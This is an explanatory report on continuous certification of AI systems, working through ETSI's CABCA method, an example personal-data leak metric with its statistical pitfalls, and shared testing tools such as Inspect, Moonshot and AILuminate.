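# Continuous certification of AI systems with shared assurance tools

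## What it means to certify an AI system continuously

Certification of an AI system is a formal statement by an independent body that the system meets specified requirements, such as a limit on how often it may leak personal data. Under continuous certification, that statement stays valid only while fresh evidence supports it. The organisation that offers the system (the provider) and its assessors gather this evidence on a schedule and whenever the system changes. They do much of this work with shared assurance tools, which are test suites, evidence collectors and record formats that many organisations use in the same way. An AI system can change several times between conventional audits, which typically take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, an outline of the method by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS.

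Suppose a company sells customer-support teams an AI assistant that reads incoming tickets, summarises them and drafts replies. An independent body certifies the assistant in January. In March, the supplier of the underlying language model replaces that model with a newer one. In June, a hospital considering buying the assistant reads the certificate. It is still true that in January assessors had enough evidence that the assistant met the listed requirements, but the certificate gives the hospital no evidence about the assistant now on sale. The new model may leak more or less personal data than the old one, and nobody knows which unless someone has repeated the tests since the change.

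### Who tests, audits, certifies and accredits

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international standard vocabulary for certification, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. For example, the provider's engineers or an outside laboratory could test the assistant by feeding it a thousand sample tickets and counting the drafts that contain a phone number. In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information, from logs to interviews, and judges objectively how far the object meets the specified requirements. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for demonstrating that an object meets such requirements, and it includes tests, audits and inspections, though the result can be negative.

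Whether a statement of conformity counts as certification depends on who makes it. A provider that vouches for its own product is the "first party", and its statement is a declaration. A customer, or a regulator acting for consumers, is a "second party" because it has a user's interest in the product. Only a "third party", independent of the provider and without a user's interest, can certify. An outside consultant who audits on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

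An accreditation body, one level higher, attests that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. In November 2025, for example, the American accreditation body ANAB accredited the inspection company DEKRA to certify organisations to a standard for AI management, according to DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025). ISO writes such standards but issues no certificates, according to its *Conformity assessment*. The relying party, here the hospital, acts on the certificate. A statement of conformity gives that party assurance, but ISO/IEC caution that it is not in itself a legal or contractual guarantee.

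The vocabulary also includes surveillance, which means repeating assessment activities systematically so that the statement of conformity stays valid. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. So a certificate with a yearly check is already continuous in a weak sense. The newer schemes change how often the checks run, what triggers them, and how much of the work is automated.

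### Three documents that are easy to confuse

The hospital may receive any of three documents from a provider who describes its assistant as "certified", and they cover different things.

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, allocation of responsibility and procedures for handling risk. The scope can be as narrow as a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The certifier ERM CVS, in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, describes the usual cycle as a two-stage initial audit, followed by surveillance audits and recertification after three years. This process does not make the assistant a certified product. Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025),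 the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion on a service company's internal controls, such as who can log in to its servers and how staff approve changes to code. The company chooses which of five categories the report covers (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for each. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For example, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the security controls, as of 1 August 2025, on the evaluation platform of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks. The auditor signed it four and a half months later, on 16 December, and warned that changing conditions could make the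 controls inadequate. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2 2024* (2025) covers the security, availability and confidentiality controls on an AI-based service over the twelve months to September 2024. None of these three categories covers whether a model's answers are correct.

A certificate for a particular AI system comes closest to what the hospital wants. Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, explain how this works under existing product certification rules. A certification body inspects, audits and lab-tests the datasets, model, software and hardware, then judges the results against a scheme written for that type of product. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already described such a procedure for a single machine-learning application, with a meeting to fix the scope, a document review, interviews, a technical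 inspection and a later monitoring audit. AIUC-1, a recent scheme for AI agents, also aims to certify particular systems.

Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's accreditation body, think the procedures are largely in place but agreed measures are missing. No standard sets how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, or when a model counts as robust. For complex models such as deep neural networks, they therefore call certificates for management systems "the only trust anchor available". They reason that a well-run organisation monitors the conditions in which the model operates and controls some of its inputs and outputs, which limits the damage an unpredictable model can do. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the hospital relying on the document that is least directly about the assistant. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody tested the March model, but the hospital would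 still need to see the result. Management-system and product certification can work together, since ISO/IEC allow a product scheme to reuse a management-system certificate to avoid duplicate tests.

### What changes after the assessment

The model is the most visible part of the assistant that can change after January, but it isn't the only one. The provider can rewrite the prompts, the standing instructions that steer the model, in an afternoon without touching any code. It can also give the assistant new tools, so that a system that used to draft replies about refunds now pays them. The data drifts as tickets and help-centre articles become less like the material the assessors used. The users change too, and hospital staff will paste in patients' details where earlier customers asked about parcels. Somebody may also publish a new way of hiding instructions in a ticket, which would make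 the evidence out of date even though the assistant hasn't changed.

A provider controls its own prompts and tools, so it can test changes to them before each release. But it can't control what attackers or customers do, and it may not hear about a supplier's update. Reassessment therefore needs to happen on a regular schedule as well as after specified events. There is little guidance on this, and the AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers drift in a model's performance when developers retrain it or change the underlying technology.

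The effect of a change also depends on which requirements the certificate covers. Security requirements concern deliberate misuse and unauthorised access, such as an outsider reading other people's tickets or tricking the assistant into revealing them. Wider risk requirements also cover failures that happen without an attack. An assistant that resists every known attack can still misstate the refund policy or write worse replies to people whose English is poor. Privacy falls under both kinds of requirement, because either an attack or a careless summary can expose personal data.

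Some continuous certification schemes cover only security. DNV's *CertifAI*, for instance, describes an EU project on continuous cybersecurity certification that runs from September 2023 to August 2026. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), specification TS 104 008 from ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, covers accuracy, robustness, avoidance of unwanted bias, accountability, privacy and security. A hospital that is told a system is "certified" needs the list of requirements to know which of these properties were examined.

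### Tools for testing, collecting and recording

Shared assurance tools do different jobs. Some test behaviour by running the AI system on set tasks and scoring the output. METR's platform, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed, runs such tests on AI models in sealed-off computing environments.

Other tools collect evidence about controls, such as whether former employees still have accounts or whether a second engineer reviewed a change. METR also lists one of these, the commercial compliance platform Vanta, among its software.

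Another group records evidence and passes it on. Fraunhofer FOKUS describe a common programming interface that delivers measurements in a standard form, so outside auditors can assess them independently. *EMERALD* (2025) concerns managing evidence for cloud services, where the mix of international, national and industry certification schemes complicates compliance.

One product may do several of these jobs, but each can fail in a different way. A weak test suite can give a system too high a score, and a good recording tool will then preserve that inflated score accurately. Complete records of access controls don't show whether the drafted replies are accurate.

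One reason to share assurance tools is to make results comparable. Kuch and Kirmes distinguish the tests that developers run for themselves from those fit for conformity assessment. Tests for conformity assessment must be standardised and validated so that two assessors examining the same system, or one assessor examining two systems, get comparable results. A provider's in-house test may be better but still leave customers unable to compare products.

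### From accounting to cloud services to AI

Accountants faced the problem of stale audits decades earlier. In the late 1980s, as company records moved into large databases, researchers began proposing software that would audit transactions as they went through. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), from Bell Labs, described one such system. By 1999 the Canadian and American accountants' institutes had defined continuous auditing as a method by which independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, issued at the same time as the events they cover or shortly after.

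The idea entered certification through cloud computing. In *Continuous auditing certification*, a 2019 white paper from the EU-funded project EU-SEC, Knoblauch observed that changes to a cloud provider's security practices go unaudited until the next official check. The white paper offers three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the provider continuously assesses itself. At the middle level, it adds this self-assessment to a conventional third-party certificate. At the highest level, an independent auditor also controls the continuous assessment.

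*Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification* (Pannetrat, 2020) describes how the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, planned to run such a scheme. The provider first passes a conventional audit, in which the auditor also checks that the monitoring tools are trustworthy. The tools then report to the Alliance at set intervals, such as every four hours, and a public registry shows the service as compliant. A provider that reports failures, or stops reporting, loses its entry unless it fixes the problem within a fixed period. Pannetrat reports that a pilot for a large Spanish financial institution showed that this was feasible, and that the hard part was turning general control objectives into things a machine can measure.

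Continuous certification is harder still for AI, because the accuracy or fairness of a drafted reply is much harder to measure with software than whether a backup restored correctly. *AuditMAI* (2024), which explicitly borrows the idea of continuous AI auditing from finance, found no clear standards, requirements or technical tools for it. ETSI's January 2026 specification provides a method, Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA), and keeps much of the cloud project's vocabulary. ETSI proposes this voluntary method as a way to meet the intent of the EU's AI Act, which does not prescribe this kind of continuous assessment.

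### The CABCA cycle and the periodic audit

ETSI explains the method by comparing it with a conventional audit under ISO 19011:2018, the international guideline for auditing management systems.

| Stage | Periodic audit | CABCA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors identify them once for each audit | *Scoping*: the provider compiles a standing specification before any cycle runs |
| Planning | Auditors set objectives, scope and a plan | *Operationalization*: the provider turns requirements into metrics, thresholds and automated measurements |
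| Evidence | Auditors interview, observe and read documents during a fixed period | *Evidence gathering*: programmed measurements draw on logs, test results and other material from the system |
| Analysis | Auditors weigh the evidence, often using judgement | *Analysis*: software compares results with the thresholds and flags deviations |
| Reporting | Auditors issue a formal report at the end | *Reporting*: each cycle updates the report and the conformity status |
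| Follow-up | Auditors verify corrections as a separate step | *Follow-up*: the next round of measurements shows whether a correction worked |

The process in the right-hand column still relies on human judgement, but at an earlier point. In a periodic audit, people interpret the evidence after collecting it, whereas under CABCA they decide beforehand what will count as a pass, and software applies that decision repeatedly. A badly chosen metric would therefore give the same wrong pass every week. To guard against this, ETSI has stakeholders review and approve the operationalization before the first cycle, and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

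The provider leads the scoping and operationalization and keeps the measurements running. It may then record the result itself or give an outside assessor access to the report and the evidence. Where applicable, the assessor verifies or accepts the provider's choice of scope and metrics. If the provider wants a certificate, an accredited certification body audits the same material. With direct access to the evidence, that body could maintain a "living certificate" whose status changes with the results.

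One of ETSI's worked examples is an assistant for support tickets, and its check for leaked personal data runs every week and at every deployment. On that schedule, if the provider knew about the replacement, the March model would have been checked at deployment, and by June the hospital could have read a result for the assistant then on sale. But a supplier can change a model behind an unchanged interface without the provider knowing, and then the weekly run is the first check that could catch the difference.

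## Turning requirements into measurable tests

Before anyone can run a weekly check on the ticket assistant, someone must define what the assistant includes. The provider sells it as one product, but it combines a supplier's language model, the provider's standing instructions, a store of help-centre articles, an output filter and whichever tools a customer switches on. A certificate can cover all of these components or only one.

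### What the certificate covers

Suppose the January certificate covers "drafting replies to retail customers, in English, without access to external tools". The hospital buys the assistant, connects it to the appointment system and gives it messages from patients, some in Polish. The January tests provide no evidence of how it behaves there. A careful buyer would find these limits disclosed in the scope statement, but a buyer who sees only a product name beside a certification mark will probably assume that the certificate covers the product on sale.

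A scope can also be too narrow in less visible ways. The assessors may have tested the language model alone, without the instructions and articles that shape its replies. They may have scanned the replies for personal data but not the logs. Or they may have tested an assistant that only drafted replies for a person to send, while the version on sale sends replies and pays refunds itself. Errors that the person would have caught then reach the customer.

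ETSI requires a CABCA report to identify the system by name, type and further details, and to identify the provider, the statement of conformity and the standards used. ETSI's example report identifies the system as "TicketClassifier v1.4". The version number helps the hospital only if the provider raises it whenever something relevant changes. If the number covers only the provider's own code, the product will still be v1.4 after the supplier's new model arrives in March.

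For parts from other companies, ETSI allows "nested" specifications. The provider's assessment can query the supplier's results through a machine-readable interface, and each company is responsible for its own contribution. The hospital could then learn whether the new model has a current status. It would still need a test of the combination, because a model that rarely leaks by itself may leak often when the provider's instructions tell it to quote tickets in full.

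Certifiers of fingerprint and face recognition faced a similar problem, since a reader that works in the laboratory may fail behind thicker glass. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the rules for one certification scheme, run by FIDO Alliance, an industry association for sign-in technology. The item under test must include data capture, processing, comparison and decision, so a vendor can't submit only its best component. A separate document lists the permitted ways to build the reader into other products. The laboratory tests a range of these and checks that nothing on the list, such as a protective cover over a camera, interferes with the reader. FIDO Alliance also notes that the false accept rate, one of its main metrics, covers only strangers who make no effort to deceive the system, so it doesn't measure resistance to a dedicated attack.

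A scope statement for the assistant could follow the same pattern.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant v1.4 with the supplier's model of 10 January, instruction set 27 and output filter 3 |
| Components | Replies, summaries and logs; the customer's own ticketing software is outside the scope |
| Uses | Retail support tickets in English; no tests on health data |
| Permissions | Reads tickets and drafts replies; cannot send them or pay refunds |
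| Requirements | Personal data in outputs and logs; no tests of whether replies are correct |
| Accepted risks | Leaks through plug-ins that customers install |
| Basis | Dates of the tests, sample sizes and the rule for deciding a pass |

The exclusions are the most useful entries for the hospital. If one reads "No tests on health data," its buyers know what further evidence to request. The accepted risks matter because, under ETSI's specification, a risk is no longer part of the assessment once the provider accepts it. A system could therefore meet every listed requirement even though the results omit the danger that most concerns the hospital.

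The last row has a precedent in laboratory testing. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, a statement of conformity must identify the results it applies to, the specifications or parts of them that the item meets or fails, and the decision rule. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, sets out these requirements.

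### From a legal duty to a programmed check

ETSI's ticket-assistant example shows how a provider turns a law into a number it can measure. The fictional provider, ACME, worries mainly that names, email addresses or phone numbers will appear in summaries or logs.

ACME first collects the requirements that apply to the system, which can come from legislation, standards, industry guidelines, contracts or its own policies. Where they conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. ACME condenses the articles on data protection by design and on robustness in the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act into one rule, that outputs and logs must not contain clear-text personal data.

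ETSI expects each source of requirements to yield metrics and allow continuous auditing. Automated assessment needs this condition, but the condition could exclude duties that are hard to measure. Providers must still meet any legal duties that the assessment leaves out.

Next, ACME sorts the rule under quality dimensions, the broad headings for the assessment. Every CABCA specification must include at least accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and avoidance of unwanted bias. ACME's excerpt on personal data uses privacy and accountability. The provider records what could go wrong under each heading. Each risk needs at least one requirement or mitigation, unless the provider accepts the risk.

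The requirement must be clear, measurable and traceable to a risk and a source. It must also specify how often the evaluation runs, which in this case is weekly and on every deployment.

A metric then turns the requirement into a quantity with a unit. ACME measures the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data, and sets a threshold of 0.5%. ETSI requires the provider to justify any threshold by the intended use and setting, and refer to the system's risk classification. ACME justifies its threshold by saying that zero would be ideal but is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. Its engineers consider a rate below 0.5% an acceptable risk.

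In the last step, ACME takes the measurement by automatically scanning production logs and a sample of outputs. The scan uses a model to recognise names, and pattern matching to find emails and phone numbers. ACME keeps the evidence for 180 days. The report for 1 July to 1 August 2025 gives a measured rate of 0.3%, a "pass" on the requirement and an overall status of "conformant".

ETSI also requires the provider to identify known sources of measurement uncertainty, including tools and AI systems that give different results when someone repeats a test. It recommends that the provider quantify the variation, for instance with a confidence interval, or document it in some other way. Because this is only a recommendation, a provider can comply without calculating an interval. If the testing tool contains AI, as ACME's name recogniser does, the uncertainty assessment must cover that AI too. The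 published excerpt of ACME's documents contains neither an interval nor a sample size.

The requirement allows no personal data, but the metric allows it in one output out of 200. A support desk that sends 10,000 replies a week could leak data in 50 of them and still conform. ACME's justification also conflates false alarms with real leaks. False alarms are a fault of the scanner, while the number of real leaks that people should tolerate depends on the harm those leaks do. A better scanner would remove false alarms as a reason for a non-zero threshold, but it would not settle how many real leaks are acceptable.

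The denominator is also a problem, because ACME counts replies and log entries together. Suppose a scan covers 1,000 replies and 9,000 log entries, and finds personal data in 20 replies and 10 entries. The combined rate is 0.3%, so the system passes, although 2% of the replies contained personal data, four times the threshold. Averaging over time can also hide a rate above the threshold. ACME's check runs weekly, but its report covers a month, and if the volume is steady, three weeks at 0.1% followed by a week at 0.9% also average 0.3%. A bad model update in the last week would produce this pattern.

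### Whether 0.3% is low enough to pass

Even with a sound metric, the verdict depends on how many outputs ACME scanned. A sample only estimates the true leak rate, and a small sample can contain few leaks by chance.

Laboratories handle this with a decision rule, which fixes in advance how uncertainty affects a pass or fail. ACME's excerpt shows the simplest kind, simple acceptance, in which the system passes if the measured value is within the limit. ILAC points out that when a result falls exactly on the limit, the chance that the true value lies outside it may be as high as 50%. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, permits simple acceptance only with a condition that controls the uncertainty, such as a cap on its size. UKAS calls a conformity decision "worthless" if nobody considers uncertainty at any stage.

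Suppose ACME's 0.3% came from six leaks in 2,000 outputs. The usual way to allow for chance is to calculate the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the true leak rate at which a sample of this size would contain six or fewer leaks only 5% of the time. Here the bound is about 0.59%, which is above the threshold. The table gives the bound for other samples. These figures are the author's own calculations, not ETSI's. They use the exact binomial formula and assume a random sample and a scanner that makes no mistakes.

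| Leaks found | Outputs scanned | Measured rate | Upper bound | Bound below 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 0% | just under 0.50% | Yes |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.46% | Yes |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 0.59% | No |
| 11 | 3,667 | 0.3% | just under 0.50% | Yes |

The first row is easy to check by hand. If the true rate were 0.5%, each output would have a 99.5% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 598 were clean would be 0.995^598, or just under 5%. The third and fourth rows have the same measured rate but opposite verdicts, so the hospital cannot tell which verdict applies if a report gives the rate without the sample size.

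Under this rule, ACME could find at most four leaks in 2,000 outputs and still pass. Laboratories call the margin between the highest measured value that passes (here 0.2%) and the limit (0.5%) a guard band. A larger sample would allow a narrower margin.

Certifiers in other fields already work this way. The FIDO Alliance requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, not just the measured error rate, to be below the limit. This is more lenient than a one-sided 95% bound, but if the interval is two-sided, as is usual, six leaks in 2,000 would still fail because the upper end would be about 0.53%.

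Six leaks in 2,000 is an inconclusive result, because a bound above the threshold doesn't prove that the system leaks too much. A scheme needs a rule for such results in advance. ILAC describes a four-way verdict (pass, conditional pass, conditional fail, fail), under which ACME's result would be a conditional pass. UKAS gives an example in which the middle outcome is a retest. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* counts sampling as a source of uncertainty and doesn't restrict what can be tested, so it could apply to an AI system, but it has no rules for inconclusive results.

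Retests also need a limit. A system that leaks in exactly 0.5% of its outputs has about a 5% chance of producing 598 clean outputs in a row. If the provider can run the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of reporting a clean run rises to about 40%. Frequent automated testing makes repeated attempts easy, so the evidence should include every run.

### Leaks that the scanner misses

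A scanner that misses leaks lowers the measured leak rate without making the system safer. Ignoring false alarms and sampling error, the true rate is the measured rate divided by the share of leaks the scanner finds. If the scanner finds 60% of leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% corresponds to a true rate of 0.5%. If it finds fewer, the same measured rate means that the system exceeds the 0.5% threshold even though its report shows a pass.

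Whether a scanner meets that threshold depends on the text and the kind of data. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested ACME's combination of name recognition and patterns on 100 synthetic résumés. The combination caught all 900 pieces of personal data, while patterns alone caught 88.9%, missing every referee's name. But the résumés were tidy and shared one layout, so the scanner may catch less in tickets that customers write in a hurry.

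*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) used messier text, with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that also combines patterns with name recognition, found 78% of the personal data overall but only 46% of locations. At 78% detection, ACME's 0.3% would mean a true rate of about 0.38%, and at 46%, about 0.66%. These conversions are rough because the paper counts individual items and ACME counts whole outputs.

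Detection is much worse for some kinds of data. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of the data in the most sensitive category. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared Presidio with detectors from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on scanned documents, and none of the four could detect seven of the eleven sensitive types recorded. A leak rate measured with a scanner omits data the scanner wasn't built to find, so the scope statement should list the types of personal data that the scan covers.

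False alarms push the measured rate the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction for both errors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of leaking outputs that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of clean outputs that it doesn't flag. If ACME's scanner has a specificity of 99.7%, it wrongly flags three clean outputs in every thousand. That would account for the whole measured rate of 0.3%, so the estimated true rate would be zero. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 78%, the estimate is about 0.26%. With perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 50%, it is 0.6%. A measured rate of 0.3% could therefore come from a system with no leaks or from a failing one.

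To use the formula, ACME would need a calibration set of outputs that people have checked by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The formula also can't correct a measured rate of zero. A clean run of 598 outputs is good evidence if the scanner finds most leaks, but a scanner that finds none would produce the same result.

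### What software can measure and what people must judge

Personal data is one of the easier subjects to test, because people can usually agree on whether a reply contains a phone number. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a Swiss certification scheme that covers harder ones. Working with the certification company CertX, they analysed 38 standards, laws and guidelines and derived a list of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". They started with reliability and transparency, where automation was easier. Reliability now has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance, and they identified more than 55 metrics for it. Human oversight has 62 objectives but only 65 means of compliance. They found no established technical methods or metrics for areas like human oversight, and no universally accepted metrics for fairness.

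In the hospital, software could record how often staff edit or reject the assistant's drafts and how long they spend on each one. It could also confirm that someone approves every reply before it is sent. But if staff approve 98% of drafts within four seconds, they may be approving without reading, or the drafts may be short and good. To find out which, an assessor would have to watch people work and ask whether they have the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the assistant.

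Measurement can still make such judgements more dependable. In an example from UKAS, a person classifies a smell, and the laboratory may report the result only if it prepared the sample by a set method, kept it within a set temperature range, and used an examiner who scored at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency test. An assessor of the assistant could similarly plant personal data in some drafts and count how many of them the staff catch. The count would measure how well oversight works for that kind of error, but a person would still have to decide whether that is good enough.

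The same is true of residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider's precautions. A scan can estimate that one reply in 300 contains personal data, but it can't establish whether patients should accept that in return for faster answers. That depends on what leaks, who sees it and what happens when the hospital has no assistant.

People also have to choose the right things to measure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and a separate automated gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across all batches, the reviewers found recurring problems such as phantom items in the basket and orders that went wrong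 at confirmation.

The scoring model detected many of these. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but it had no category for errors in the basket or at confirmation, so it filed nearly all of those under brand voice. Half of the 30 recurring problems fell into areas without a category. The scores also had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In ETSI's terms, the company had left out quality dimensions and had set no working threshold for the ones it included.

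The exact proportions come from one company's product and won't carry over to others. But no increase in sample size would have fixed this gate, and people found the problem only by reading the conversations. A CABCA scheme could schedule such reading and use the findings in the next revision of the metrics, since ETSI already makes earlier results an input to operationalization.

### Who should set the threshold

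ETSI has the provider lead operationalization, and Forster and colleagues likewise have the applicant make the initial risk assessment, which the certifier then verifies. This is practical because the provider knows the system best, but it also lets the provider choose the metric, threshold, scanner and sample for a test it wants to pass. ETSI's safeguards are the written justification and the stakeholders' approval. Both are weaker than they look if the assessor has no outside figure to compare with ACME's 0.5%.

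In laboratory practice, ILAC assigns the choice of decision rule to the recipient of the statement of conformity, because the recipient bears the risk of a wrong verdict. However, the laboratory's customer may be the manufacturer rather than the eventual buyer. The hospital is in a similar position to that buyer. ETSI's documentation profiles give the provider every document, while a company that operates the system gets dashboards and alerts. In the worked example, ACME marks the description of its scan as confidential, so the hospital might see the threshold and the verdict without learning how ACME measured the rate.

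Common thresholds would help buyers compare products, including small customers who can't judge a technical justification, and would stop providers from choosing limits they already meet. The FIDO Alliance sets such thresholds. Fingerprint and face readers it certifies must wrongly reject fewer than 7% or 5% of legitimate users, depending on the level of certification. For face checks in remote identity verification, the limit on wrongly accepted strangers is 1 in 100 at the lower level and 1 in 3,000 at the higher. The vendor chooses how strict the matching is, but must keep that setting fixed during testing and use it to measure both error rates. This prevents a vendor from using a strict setting to keep strangers out and a loose one to let users in. A limit on leaks also needs a second measure, because an assistant that refuses every ticket leaks nothing. The provider should have to report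 how many tickets the assistant handled usefully at the same settings.

The argument for fitting thresholds to each use is that the same leak rate can do more harm in one setting than in another. Leaking a name in a reply about a parcel is usually a nuisance, but leaking it with a diagnosis can do lasting damage. Volume matters too, since a 0.5% rate means one leak a week for a shop that sends 200 replies a week and 500 for a company that sends 100,000. A single limit could be too loose for a hospital and needlessly strict for a shop, and providers would have little reason to improve once they had met it.

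Setting a threshold too early is also risky. The FIDO Alliance set its limit on false rejections at 3% in a 2017 draft and raised it to 5% in 2020. Its limit on accepting fakes, such as a copied fingerprint, fell from 20% for most types of fake in 2018 to 7% in 2020, and in 2021 it offered levels at 15% and 7%. These limits changed even though the field had international standards for running the tests, so a common leak threshold for AI assistants would probably need at least as much revision.

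Much of this disagreement is about where to set the limit, and a scheme can standardise the test method before anyone agrees on that. A shop and a hospital could use the same rules for what counts as a leak, whether replies and logs go into one rate, how confident the verdict must be and how many retests a provider may run. Two providers' figures would then be comparable even if their limits differed. A scheme could then offer a few levels, as FIDO Alliance does, and let the customer or the regulator choose the level for that use. The provider would still propose metrics and run the tests, but it would no longer decide how much risk other people should accept. ETSI's order of authority allows this, because a limit in a harmonised standard would override the provider's own policy. Where no such limit exists, ACME's 0.5% applies unless an assessor or a customer refuses it.

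## Choosing shared tools and checking that they work

When ACME deploys a new version of the assistant, there are no production logs to scan yet, so ACME has to give the assistant test tickets and check its replies for personal data. Other providers need much the same test, and several public institutes and industry groups now maintain tools that anyone can use to run one. A certificate based on such a tool is only as reliable as the tool, so somebody has to test the tool as well.

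### How an automated test runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for testing language models, builds each test from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the test cases, each with an input and a target, which is either the right answer or instructions for grading. The solver turns each input into a result. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply, while others run a longer conversation or let the model use tools. The scorer compares the result with the target, by matching text or by having another model grade it. Inspect keeps a log, so a reviewer can read individual replies as well as the total score.

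For the ticket assistant, ACME's engineers could write 2,000 fictional tickets and plant a phone number or an email address in each as the target. The scorer then only has to look for that target, which is easier than searching for anything that resembles personal data. It can still miss leaks. If the assistant rewrites 07700 900123 as +44 7700 900123, a scorer that looks only for exact matches will mark the reply as clean.

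The engineers also have to connect the right system to Inspect. The basic Inspect command specifies only a model, so it leaves the rest of the assistant untested. ACME can test the whole assistant with Inspect's bridge for agents built with other software, but this takes extra work.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a ticket that produces a clean reply once may produce a leak the next time. ACME should therefore run each ticket several times. Five runs of 2,000 tickets give 10,000 replies, but these are weaker evidence than replies to 10,000 different tickets, because a ticket that causes a leak in one run is more likely to cause one in the others. The result is a leak rate with an uncertainty interval that must allow for this clustering.

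### Three tools now in common use

Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, in a separate library maintained by Generality Labs, a London nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) dates from 26 September. By 23 November the library required version 0.3.285 or later of Inspect, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

Project Moonshot is a testing toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government agency IMDA. An index of software projects listed *Moonshot* at version 0.7.6 in February 2026. According to the foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, Moonshot's tests for applications built on language models cover hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

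AILuminate is a family of safety and security benchmarks from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that a total of 109 models were tested.

| Tool | Owner | Version | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | At least 0.3.285 (November 2026) | Over 200 ready-made tests, plus any that users write |
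| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | 0.7.6 (February 2026) | Four common risks in applications, plus tests that users add |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Safety 1.0; Jailbreak 0.5 (draft) | Twelve categories of hazard in general-purpose chat |

Inspect and Moonshot are software for running tests that the user chooses. If ACME reports that it "tested with Inspect", the hospital learns which software ran but not what ACME measured. AILuminate is itself a test, with its own prompts, scorer and grades.

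Most of those grades are relative to a reference system. MLCommons awards "Good" to a system that gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, at fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A grade of "Good" therefore can't show whether a system meets a threshold such as ACME's 0.5%, and an unchanged system's grade could change if MLCommons chose a new reference. The safety benchmark also tests only single replies, so it excludes hazards that emerge over repeated interactions, such as bias. ETSI requires every CABCA specification to cover unwanted bias, so a provider would need another test for that.

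### What to check before relying on a tool

Before relying on a tool for certification, an assessor should qualify it, which means collecting evidence that it is good enough for that particular use. The assessor starts with what the tool measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators precisely define the property being measured in advance, list what the test leaves out and, where possible, read the test items.

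Reading a test's prompts can show that it doesn't measure everything its name suggests. A "privacy" test might consist entirely of hostile requests for other people's data. An assistant could refuse all of them and still copy a patient's phone number into a routine summary. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested for this second kind of leak because agents also expose data in ordinary use, for example when they fail to understand how sensitive it is. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, helps by analysing prompt by prompt which capabilities a benchmark measures.

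The International Network's guidance mainly concerns capability, meaning how well a model can perform a task. It excludes tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), adversarial tests and most of the problems specific to testing agents. ACME's leak rate measures a propensity, so the guidance applies to it only by analogy. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST was seeking comments on a similar draft about automated benchmarks (NIST, 2026).

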